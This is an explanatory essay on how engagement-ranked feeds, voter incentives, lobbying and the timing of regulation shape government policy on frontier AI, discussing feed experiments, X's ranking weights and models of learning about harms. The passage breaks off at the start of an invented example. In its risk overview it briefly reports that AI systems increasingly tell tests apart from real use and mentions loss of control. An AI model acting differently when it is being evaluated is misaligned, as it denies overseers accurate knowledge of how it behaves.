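# How Social Media and Electoral Politics Shape Government Responses to Frontier AI

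## How public attention and elections reach AI policy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. These models handle many kinds of task, from writing text and software to operating a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments have had to decide whether to make these companies test their models before release, punish them for damage afterwards, help them grow, or leave them alone. Most of the officials who decide are elected or answer to someone who is. Officials and voters hear about AI partly through social media feeds that promote some messages over others, and officials weigh each decision against votes, donations and their party's position.

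### The harms, and two ways to regulate them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of AI into three groups. Malicious use covers scams, fake intimate images, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from chatbots inventing facts to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or people's growing reliance on AI for their own judgments, come from widespread use.

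The evidence across that range is very uneven. Scams and non-consensual images have many documented victims, though they have rarely been counted systematically. The case that loss of control is a risk rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time could not yet cause a loss of control, but were improving at relevant skills and more often distinguishing tests from real use. This unevenness matters politically because a committee can hear testimony from victims of fake nude images, but not from anyone who has lived through a loss of control.

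Safety-based policy tries to prevent harm by requiring tests, limits or delay in advance. The alternative is to penalize whoever caused the harm afterward. American drug law shows the difference. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. No law then required the company to test a medicine for safety. Federal inspectors could seize the product only because its label was false, since an "elixir" had to contain alcohol and this one had none. In 1938 Congress required makers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

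For AI, a safety-based rule might require a company to check, before anyone outside the company uses a model, whether it can help a novice build a weapon. The most demanding version is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities so that testing and safeguards can keep up. Penalties have the advantage of needing no forecast, and they also deter in advance if the company expects a court to hold it liable and has the money to pay. They work badly for a harm so large that no company could pay for it. As of early 2026, most safety testing at AI companies was voluntary. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, and a few jurisdictions were starting to turn such practices into law. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of when to regulate an "evidence dilemma", since early rules may turn out useless or harmful and late ones leave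 people exposed until they take effect.

### How a feed ranks posts

A platform has far more posts than any user will read, so it has to rank them. Engagement ranking orders a feed by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep watching. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that most major platforms use such a system.

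X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest one to inspect. X (2026) describes the steps in the documentation for its published code. The system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before, and passes them to a machine-learning model. From the user's history the model predicts the probability of each possible action on each post. The system then multiplies every probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

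score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

X's ranking algorithm gives positive weights to likes and replies and negative weights to blocks and reports. X released the weights in August 2026, according to the TechCrunch account in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* went through the roughly sixty terms, which include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report.

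Suppose a user might see either of two posts about AI, one explaining a proposed testing rule and the other accusing a company's chief executive of gambling with children's lives. The weights below are X's from August 2026, and the percentages are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post explaining the rule | Post accusing the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% → 0.020 | 3% → 0.015 |
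| Reply | 5 | 0.2% → 0.010 | 2% → 0.100 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% → 0.020 | 0.1% → 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0% → 0 | 0.01% → −0.023 |
| Score | | 0.050 | 0.112 |

The accusation scores more than twice as high as the explanation because this user is ten times as likely to reply to it, even though they are less likely to like it. The result depends heavily on the viewer. For a user with a 0.05 percent chance of reporting the accusation, its score drops to 0.018, below the explanation's. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to a tally of past reactions, so *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rejects the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. After adding up the weighted predictions, the system makes further adjustments, such as multiplying the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 and lowering the scores of an author's second and third posts.

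None of these predictions concerns whether a post is true or whether its subject is important. X has separate rules that can hide a post or limit its reach, and the August release also let users look up such labels on their own posts, according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). The company can change any of these settings at any time. By early December 2026, Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like had a weight of 0.708 and a tap on "not interested" had a weight of −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. He also found new labels that would remove a post's reply points if it baits people into replying, though he could not confirm that X had turned on that last step.

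Outsiders can still learn fairly little from published weights about which messages spread. Narayanan argued in 2023 that reach depends on how users respond to the feed and how the feed then responds to them, which a formula cannot show. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Hamburg media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argued that a model trained on people's reactions can learn a preference for anger without anyone at X programming it. This is his reading of the code from January 2026, and testing it takes experiments on real feeds. One such experiment, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), found more partisan hostility in Twitter's ranked feed than in a chronological one.

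### How issues rise and fade

A social media feed can make people think about AI more without changing their opinions of it. Salience is how much an issue weighs in people's minds or votes, regardless of which side they take. A voter may favor testing rules for AI and still choose a candidate entirely on grocery prices. Polls that ask only whether people support a policy don't measure salience, so a politician who treats that support as a promise of votes will probably be disappointed.

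Framing means presenting an issue as one kind of problem, such as child safety, jobs, extinction or competition with China. The frame affects who feels responsible and which remedy looks natural. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, framing the case as a defective product makes lawsuits and age checks look like the natural response. Framing it as a sign that companies cannot control what they build supports testing every advanced model, including those that no teenager will ever use. If the harm is framed as something to accept in order to stay ahead of China, no response may seem necessary.

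People often promote competing frames after a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda, such as the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. Harms that are quick, easy to photograph and traceable to someone get more attention this way. A slow loss of entry-level jobs may hurt far more people without any single event that makes the news.

What happens next is the subject of an old and still useful account. The economist Anthony Downs proposed that public interest in domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, describes five stages:

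1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not paying attention. Conditions are often worse at this point than when people finally notice.
2. Alarmed discovery follows, usually after some dramatic event. With the alarm comes a euphoric confidence that society can fix the problem quickly, which politicians feel pressure to share.
3. People then realize the cost. A solution needs money and also sacrifices, because the arrangements that cause the problem benefit someone, often millions of people.
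4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it feels threatening, others are bored, and by then a different issue has usually reached its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in limbo, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programs born during the burst of interest tend to survive, however, and go on having some effect.

The last stage makes the cycle less gloomy than people often think, because a short burst of attention can matter for years if it leaves behind an office, a budget or a legal duty. Downs gives the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency from the early War on Poverty that kept operating after the public lost interest in poverty.

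Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, often less than 15 percent of the population, through arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they lack lasting excitement. Frontier AI fits this description only in part. Its documented victims are a minority so far, and its benefits are widespread, with at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week by the time of the 2026 safety report. But AI is exciting, and each new model gives the news media a reason to cover it again. The bigger mismatch is in the first stage. Downs expected conditions to have improved somewhat by the time the public noticed them, but AI capabilities keep growing, so the danger could be greater when people are bored with the subject than it was when they were alarmed.

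### What elections reward

Elected officials need achievements they can take credit for, such as a signed law, a new factory, or an apology forced from a company. They get little credit for preventing a catastrophe, since voters cannot see one that never happened and nobody can prove that a rule prevented it. The drawbacks of a safety rule are much easier to see, because a company can delay a product or threaten to move its offices and name the legislator responsible. A politician without strong views on AI therefore has good reason to put off safety-based policy. This incentive can reverse within a week once a visible harm has occurred, because the blame then falls on whoever did nothing.

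Candidates for Congress usually have to win a primary, the election in which a party's voters choose its nominee. In a district where one party always wins, the primary effectively decides who takes the seat, and far fewer people vote in it than in the general election. Small groups with intense opinions therefore have more influence there, and so does paid advertising. Much of that advertising comes from super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC does not have to outspend its opponents in every district, because other legislators will probably notice if it helps defeat one who wrote an AI bill.

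Most voters have no opinion on questions such as how much computing power should trigger a safety test. On unfamiliar questions, they often rely on party cues, adopting the positions of leaders they trust. These cues can build support for a policy quickly, but they can also turn a technical question into a test of party loyalty, so that a legislator who agrees with the other side risks losing support for saying so.

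Concentrated interests also have an advantage over diffuse ones, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s. Suppose a rule costs five companies $100 million each and saves 300 million people $3 each. The public gains $900 million and the companies lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. Yet each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while each member of the public has little reason to spend time defending $3. The public's side needs something to offset this, such as an organized group that already cares, a wealthy donor, or a burst of attention large enough that legislators expect voters to remember. Companies are not always united, since a large one may welcome a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

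### Who can act in the United States

Congress can write rules for the whole country, but it is the hardest body to move. A bill normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in the House, then a committee in the Senate, where most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must agree on one text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. If a bill had a 70 percent chance at each of these roughly six steps, and the chances were independent, it would become law about 12 percent of the time. Opponents need to block a bill at only one step, which they can often do quietly by persuading a committee chair never to schedule a vote. Delay also helps them, because the public may lose interest before the bill reaches the floor. Supporters can get around these steps by attaching a proposal to a budget or defense bill that Congress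 feels obliged to pass.

The president can move much faster than Congress. An executive order can direct federal agencies, set terms for government purchases and use powers that Congress has granted, such as control over exports. An order cannot create a new system of fines for AI companies unless a law authorizes it, and the next president can cancel the order.

States pass their own laws, subject to a governor's veto, which is easier when one party controls the whole state government, as it often does. A rule in a large state can affect the whole country because a company may find it simpler to follow one standard everywhere. AI companies therefore have a strong interest in preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption can replace state rules with a national standard or remove them without replacement. The state-law moratorium, a proposal Congress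 first voted on in 2025, would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for a period of years.

### Four questions for each case

Because so many people can start or stop a policy, observers can easily credit the wrong cause. Four questions help identify the right one: what drew attention to the issue, who stood to gain votes or money, what policy followed, and what else could explain that policy.

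Public attention to the deaths that preceded the drug law of 1938 seems to have changed the content of a law that was already on its way. Reformers had had a food and drug bill before Congress since 1933, so some law might well have passed without the deaths. The deaths better explain one part of it, the requirement to show that a drug is safe before selling it, which the earlier drafts lacked.

When a policy follows a burst of attention, the attention therefore did not necessarily cause it. The same accident can prompt both the posts and the bill, with neither affecting the other. Politicians also create attention themselves by holding hearings that people then discuss on social media. A court ruling, a foreign law or a quiet deal with industry may have settled the matter before most people had heard of it. In *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, the political scientist Paul Sabatier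 made a related complaint about his own field. He wanted to replace the standard picture of policymaking as a series of stages largely because it "is not a causal theory". Downs's cycle needs the same caution, since the usual order of events does not explain why a particular bill passed.

The case that a burst of public attention influenced policy is stronger if legislators changed their position after it, if they rewrote a draft to match the event that prompted it, or if a similar proposal that nobody posted about went nowhere. Timing alone is much weaker evidence, because AI is in the news so constantly that almost any vote will fall within a few weeks of some scandal or warning.

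## What studies show about feeds, lawmakers and voters

A claim that social media led to an AI law depends on several steps. Feed ranking has to change what people see, and what they see has to change their opinions or priorities. Legislators then have to notice that change and expect to gain votes by acting on it. Researchers have tested most of these steps, but separately and mostly on subjects other than AI, and the evidence is weaker for the steps closer to an actual law.

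### What ranking promotes

Users choose much of their own feed, which makes the effects of ranking hard to study. Someone who follows angry people will see angry posts however a platform sorts them. Smitha Milli and colleagues therefore compared two feeds for the same person in a February 2023 audit, reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

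The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, which on a bell curve is the distance from the middle to about the 68th percentile. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and users felt somewhat worse about the other party after reading them. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones.

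Ranking posts by what users say they want would only partly fix this. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets this way, the feed became less angry, but mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other party. Hostility toward the other party stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* reports that X's feed amplified posts that clashed with many users' values, especially those of Democrats. Democrats tend to argue with such posts, and one explanation the paper offers is that the ranking system may learn from their replies to show them more. This would fit X's published ranking weights, which favor replies over likes, but nobody has yet tested this feedback loop directly.

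X's ranking also has a political tilt, which existed before Elon Musk bought the company. For *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Twitter kept a comparison group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tilt in 2023, after Musk's purchase. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3 percent more likely. Posts from political activists appeared 27 percent more often, while posts from news organizations appeared 58 percent less often.

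Researchers have found a tilt on TikTok as well as on X. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 audits with fake accounts and found that TikTok treated Republican and Democratic accounts differently in the partisan material it recommended.

None of these studies examined posts about AI separately. A reasonable guess is that AI posts follow the same pattern as other political posts, so an activist's accusation against an AI company would spread further on X than a newspaper's report on the same company.

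### Whether a different feed changes minds

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether the anger people see in their feeds changes what they think. They built a browser extension that rearranged X feeds as they loaded, without needing X's cooperation. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, among them hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used X for ten days during the summer of 2024. After three days of ordinary feeds, the extension moved the flagged posts down for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had a control group whose feed stayed the same.

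Affective polarization is dislike of people in the other party, often measured with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the study reported in the 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, while those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The preprint equates these shifts with three years or more of the national trend in polarization.

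No one knows whether the effect is as durable as that comparison suggests, because the researchers took their last measurement the day after treatment ended. By then, the changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had disappeared. The sample also left out people who use X only on their phones and people who see almost no politics there. However, three-quarters of participants noticed no effect from the extension, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

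In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which complicates the popular idea that hostility spreads because it gets more clicks. Political posts as a whole did get more engagement than non-political ones, and about a third of the political posts in these feeds were hostile. A system that promotes political posts would therefore spread hostility even if it ranked hostile posts no higher than moderate ones. Demoting the hostile posts also had no detectable effect on how much people used X.

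Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking algorithm in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. They paid 4,965 active American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, then asked them about party loyalty, policy priorities and current events.

The effect depended on which feed people had been using. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved a combined index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change. Among the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed, switching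 to the chronological one had no detectable effect on attitudes. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarization.

The largest experiments on other platforms found no significant effect on political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly over three months. The researchers had expected chronological feeds to reduce polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

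Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested a different change to the feed over the same autumn. For part of a sample of 23,377 Facebook users, they cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. They found no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A small sample is therefore unlikely to explain why the study on X found an effect and this one did not.

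### Why the results differ

The best explanation is that turning off a ranking system does not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier and colleagues' participants began following conservative activists during their weeks on the ranked feed. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so those activists' posts would still appear after a switch back. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the ranked feed contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. The Facebook and Instagram experiment removed ranking for people who had probably used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues got the same null result when they removed ranking on X.

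A weakness of this explanation is that people's original feeds were not randomly assigned. The 24 percent who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in unmeasured ways.

Facebook users also see much less politics than X users. Nyhan and colleagues found that political content made up 6.9 percent of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020, whereas about half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political. Rearranging a mostly nonpolitical feed is a weak political treatment. The content changes in the chronological-feed experiment may also have partly cancelled out, since Facebook users saw more untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to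 cause hostility, which could explain why they found an effect on affective polarization, while switching X's whole ranking system on or off did not produce one.

Timing could matter too. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who disclosed thousands of internal documents in 2021, told reporters that the 2020 experiment came too late. By then, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported, thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would also fill a chronological feed. According to Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the Meta experiments changed affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a long-run national rise of 1.1, so they could not show whether many small effects add up over the years. According to the same analysis, there are other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much.

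The X result on current events is probably the most relevant to AI policy, because most people have held their party loyalty for a long time, while their views on testing AI models, if they have any, are recent and loosely held. But policy opinions do not always move easily. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes experiments in which YouTube recommendations on gun policy and the minimum wage had small short-term effects. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is also modest, about the distance from the 50th to the 55th percentile. It could matter in a close vote, but it would not make an indifferent public demand safety rules.

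### Whether Congress follows the public

Legislators respond to what they believe voters care about, so a feed could affect policy by drawing attention to an issue, even if it persuades nobody. Pablo Barberá and colleagues looked for this effect in *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (2019), using tweets from members of Congress and the public during the 2013–2014 Congress. They sorted the tweets by topic and tested whether a rise in one group's attention to a topic predicted a later rise in the other's, after allowing for each group's own past behavior. If senators repeatedly start tweeting about a subject a couple of days after citizens do, the public appears to be leading.

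The paper, which covered 100 policy topics, found that legislators followed more often than they led. They responded more to their own supporters than to the general public, which is sensible for a legislator who has to win a primary. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, cites the paper as evidence that the general public does not lead Congress's priorities.

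Schiff, a political scientist, applied similar methods to AI. His data were 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify three frames: innovation (growth and industry), competition (mostly with China), and ethics (such as bias, transparency, rights and safety). He then estimated how many extra tweets members of Congress sent in a week when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation.

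| Frame of the tweets | Usual congressional tweets per week | Extra tweets | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, Congress followed the public on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The influence ran mostly from the public to Congress, since a similar rise in congressional tweeting was associated with only a 2 percent rise in public tweeting. A second model that included earlier weeks and the newspaper articles gave broadly similar results.

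The 22 percent rise amounts to only one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. The ethics result is also too imprecise to rule out public influence. The trend over time is more informative. The ethics frame's share of congressional AI tweets rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while its share of public AI tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to about 8. The people tweeting #AI were apparently not the ones who persuaded members of Congress to talk about the ethics of AI. Researchers, advocacy groups and journalists are more likely to have done so.

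Schiff warns against treating these patterns as proof of cause, and people who tag their posts #AI are not representative of voters. The larger problem now is that the data end three years before ChatGPT, when few people had used a capable chatbot and Congress barely discussed frontier AI safety. His finding that legislators responded to economic talk but not to ethical talk may no longer hold.

### How the left and right talk about AI risk

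More recent studies of news and social media describe what the public hears and says about AI, but they do not test whether legislators respond. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 news sites in six countries. They used a language model to identify the harms in each article and sort them into standard categories.

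Economic and environmental harms were the most common category overall. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also emphasized these harms, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use. Both sides covered AI's risks in politicized language, but readers on the left were more likely to read about threats to jobs or the environment, and readers on the right about people using AI to do harm. A bill that requires companies to test whether their models can help criminals seems to address the right's concern more directly than the left's.

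The researchers could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so the sample favors free news sites. Earlier findings on outlets' political leaning are also mixed. According to Allaham and colleagues, a 2018 study of British news found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, but a later study of British headlines found no strong polarization.

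Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analyzed millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They identified three main debates, one of which centered on whether to speed up or slow down AI development. They also warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on a familiar frame. Much of the audience may therefore mistake a legislator's proposal for a narrow testing rule for a plan to stop AI.

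Ordinary users often complain about problems that affect them directly. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Concern grew about AI agents that leak private data, employers that adopt AI too early, and the grief people feel when a company shuts down their AI companion. Experts' lists can miss harms like this grief.

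These posts cannot show how common any worry is. The researchers chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American. When checked by hand, about 30 percent of the posts the model had flagged were not about AI harm. A legislator's office that scanned Reddit for voters' concerns would face the same problems and probably wouldn't check for them.

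### What voters reward

Even if the public cares and a legislator notices, the legislator still has to choose between preventing a harm and responding to one. The best-known evidence on which choice wins votes comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results across American counties. They found that the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but found no detectable gain from spending on preparedness.

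Preparedness was a much better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. At that rate, a president who moved $10 million from relief to preparedness would prevent about $150 million in damage, but the president's party would lose the votes that the relief would have won.

The word "myopic" in the title suggests that voters are at fault for ignoring the future, but voters who cannot see what they are getting could produce the same result. The two explanations lead to different predictions for AI. If voters discount future harms, a politician will get little credit for a testing rule, however well the public understands it. If they just fail to notice prevention, a loud public fight over a testing bill could earn its sponsor some credit before any disaster happens.

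AI also differs from floods in ways that weaken the comparison. Floods recur, so officials can estimate what a levee is worth, but nobody has a comparable record for losing control of an AI system. Most of the cost of a testing rule also falls on companies rather than the federal budget, which may make the rule more attractive to voters but makes it less attractive to donors. Healy and Malhotra's result is good evidence that voters under-reward prevention in one area of policy. Extending it to AI is plausible but remains an inference.

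### From attention to law

Several teams compared real feeds and found large differences, which is strong evidence that ranking changes what people see. The evidence that these differences change people is weaker, with small effects under some conditions and none under others. The evidence that public attention leads to congressional attention comes from patterns of timing, and for AI those patterns predate ChatGPT. None of these studies measured the link between legislators' tweets and their votes. Legislators can tweet about AI without risk, but they can lose donations and allies by voting for a safety rule.

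Feeds could influence laws in some ways that do not depend on average public opinion, and the null results on Facebook and Instagram provide little evidence about these. A feed might stir up a few thousand committed supporters whom a legislator fears in a primary. Legislators and their staff also read feeds and may mistake what they see there for what voters think. And when a platform rewards angry posts, politicians and campaigners may learn to write more of them, which changes what appears in everyone's feed, whether or not it is chronological. All three are plausible, and Barberá and colleagues' finding about supporters is some evidence for the first.

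No experiment has tested whether changing social media feeds changes AI law, and one would be hard to run. A platform would have to alter feeds in randomly chosen congressional districts for months or years, then compare how the representatives voted. Even then, the results would be hard to interpret because Congress holds few votes on AI, people talk to others outside their district, and a federal law applies to every district.

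## Why waiting for evidence can leave regulators too weak to act

If legislators put off a safety rule until they know enough to write a good one, the companies they want to regulate may by then be able to stop them. But legislators who get little credit for preventing a harm have a respectable reason to wait, because often nobody does know enough yet.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a government can most easily change the course of a new technology before it knows what harm the technology will do. Once the harm is clear, people and businesses already depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people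 built and used cars, but nobody could foresee what exhaust fumes would do to city air.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he advised governments to keep alternatives available and to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. He was wary of anything that takes years to build, costs a lot up front and needs its own infrastructure. Frontier AI only partly meets his criteria. Its data centers are the kind of project he warned about. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

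*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the environmental law professor Edward Parson, compares the dilemma with several decades of cases and finds it real but less crippling than it sounds. Governments have done well when a new product causes harm in a familiar way. For example, chemists can predict what a new engine will emit. Governments have done worse when the way a product causes harm is new, when the harm depends on how people choose to use it, or when the technology is too broad to define. Parson gives AI as an example of a technology that is too broad, and frontier AI arguably also has the other two problems. He also points out that regulating late is good enough only if the damage is not sudden or permanent. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before cutting their emissions, which worked because the air could recover.

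### When it pays to learn by doing

Waiting only helps if someone learns something in the meantime. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this problem, and its answer depends on where the knowledge comes from. In the model, a planner decides how widely people may use AI in each of two periods. Use in the first period, x₁, runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full use brings a benefit b per period. With probability µ, the technology is harmful and also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor δ, which is below 1.

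Gans assumes that the planner can discover the harm only through use. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals x₁, so a ban teaches nothing and full adoption reveals everything. If no harm appears, the planner lowers the estimated probability of harm to

µ̃ = µ(1 − x₁) / [µ(1 − x₁) + (1 − µ)]

A planner who starts at 35 percent and sees no harm at half adoption would go down to about 21 percent.

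Suppose first that the planner can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Full adoption is then worth

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last term is the benefit of continuing in the second period, which the planner does only if AI turned out to be safe. The total is positive when µ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff formula implies a plus.) Without learning, the planner would adopt AI only if µ were below b/d.

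With invented values of b = 1 for the benefit, d = 4 for the harm and δ = 0.9 for the discount factor, learning raises the highest acceptable risk of harm from 25 percent to about 39 percent. A planner who puts the risk at 35 percent expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and gain 0.585 in the second, for a net gain of 0.185. Even a planner this pessimistic should therefore allow AI in order to learn whether it is harmful.

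The result changes if nobody can withdraw the technology. Full adoption is worth (1 + δ)(b − µd), which is −0.76 with the same numbers, because the planner cannot stop the harm after discovering it. Gans finds that an optimistic planner should then start more cautiously, while a mildly pessimistic one may still allow a little use to learn.

Gans was responding to the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, whose *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) recommends gradual adoption while society learns about the risks. They assume that this knowledge arrives with time, however few people use the technology, as it might from laboratory research. Some AI harms can be studied that way, but others become clear only through use. Researchers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack before its release, but they can't test in a laboratory what ten years of AI companions will do to friendship.

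### How growth becomes political power

Gans treats the ability to withdraw AI as a fact about the technology, but for Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, it depends on politics. His *Regulating AI* (2025), a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, keeps Gans's assumption that people learn about harm through use and adds that the industry gains political power as it grows. The industry can use that power to stop the regulator from acting on what it has learned. The regulator therefore has to learn enough to justify acting before the industry is powerful enough to block it.

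Callander uses no equations, but his idea fits into Gans's formula with one more term. Let p be the chance that the industry can block a withdrawal after the harm has appeared. Full adoption is then worth

b − µd + δ[(1 − µ)b − µp(d − b)]

This is Gans's reversible case when p, the chance that the industry can block the regulator, is 0, and his irreversible case when p is 1. With the numbers above, the experiment stops being worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.2. For Callander, p rises with the same growth that produces the knowledge.

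According to Callander, an industry's political power depends on how many votes depend on the industry, how much the public likes it, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live where elections are close, not on size alone. He also expects this power to distort the technology. The first successful companies can lobby for standards that suit their own approach, so later companies copy it rather than try something that might be safer or better.

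There is some evidence that influence grows with the industry. According to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, clients hired 1,552 lobbyists on AI issues in 2022 and 3,410 in 2023. These figures count a lobbyist once for each client, so the number of individual lobbyists was smaller. Washington also became far more interested in AI after ChatGPT's release, which would have brought in lobbyists even if the industry had not grown.

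In Parson's environmental cases, by contrast, supporters of pollution controls often lost the first round or two but won later, because the pollution had become too large to dismiss and engineers had found cheaper ways to reduce it. An industry's growth can create victims and opponents as well as lobbyists. Callander's argument is strongest where the benefits of a technology are obvious to millions of users and the harm is hard to see or has not happened yet, so it applies much better to loss of control over AI than to fake nude images.

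The industry in Callander's race also starts out weak, but Google, Microsoft and Meta were powerful in Washington long before they sold chatbots. So a regulator may have had only a very short time to act without much resistance.

### An illustrative race

In this invented example, an industry produces 1 unit in its first year and grows at a constant rate. Its harm becomes clear once total output since the start reaches 15. The regulator can act only while yearly output is below 6, because a larger industry can block it.

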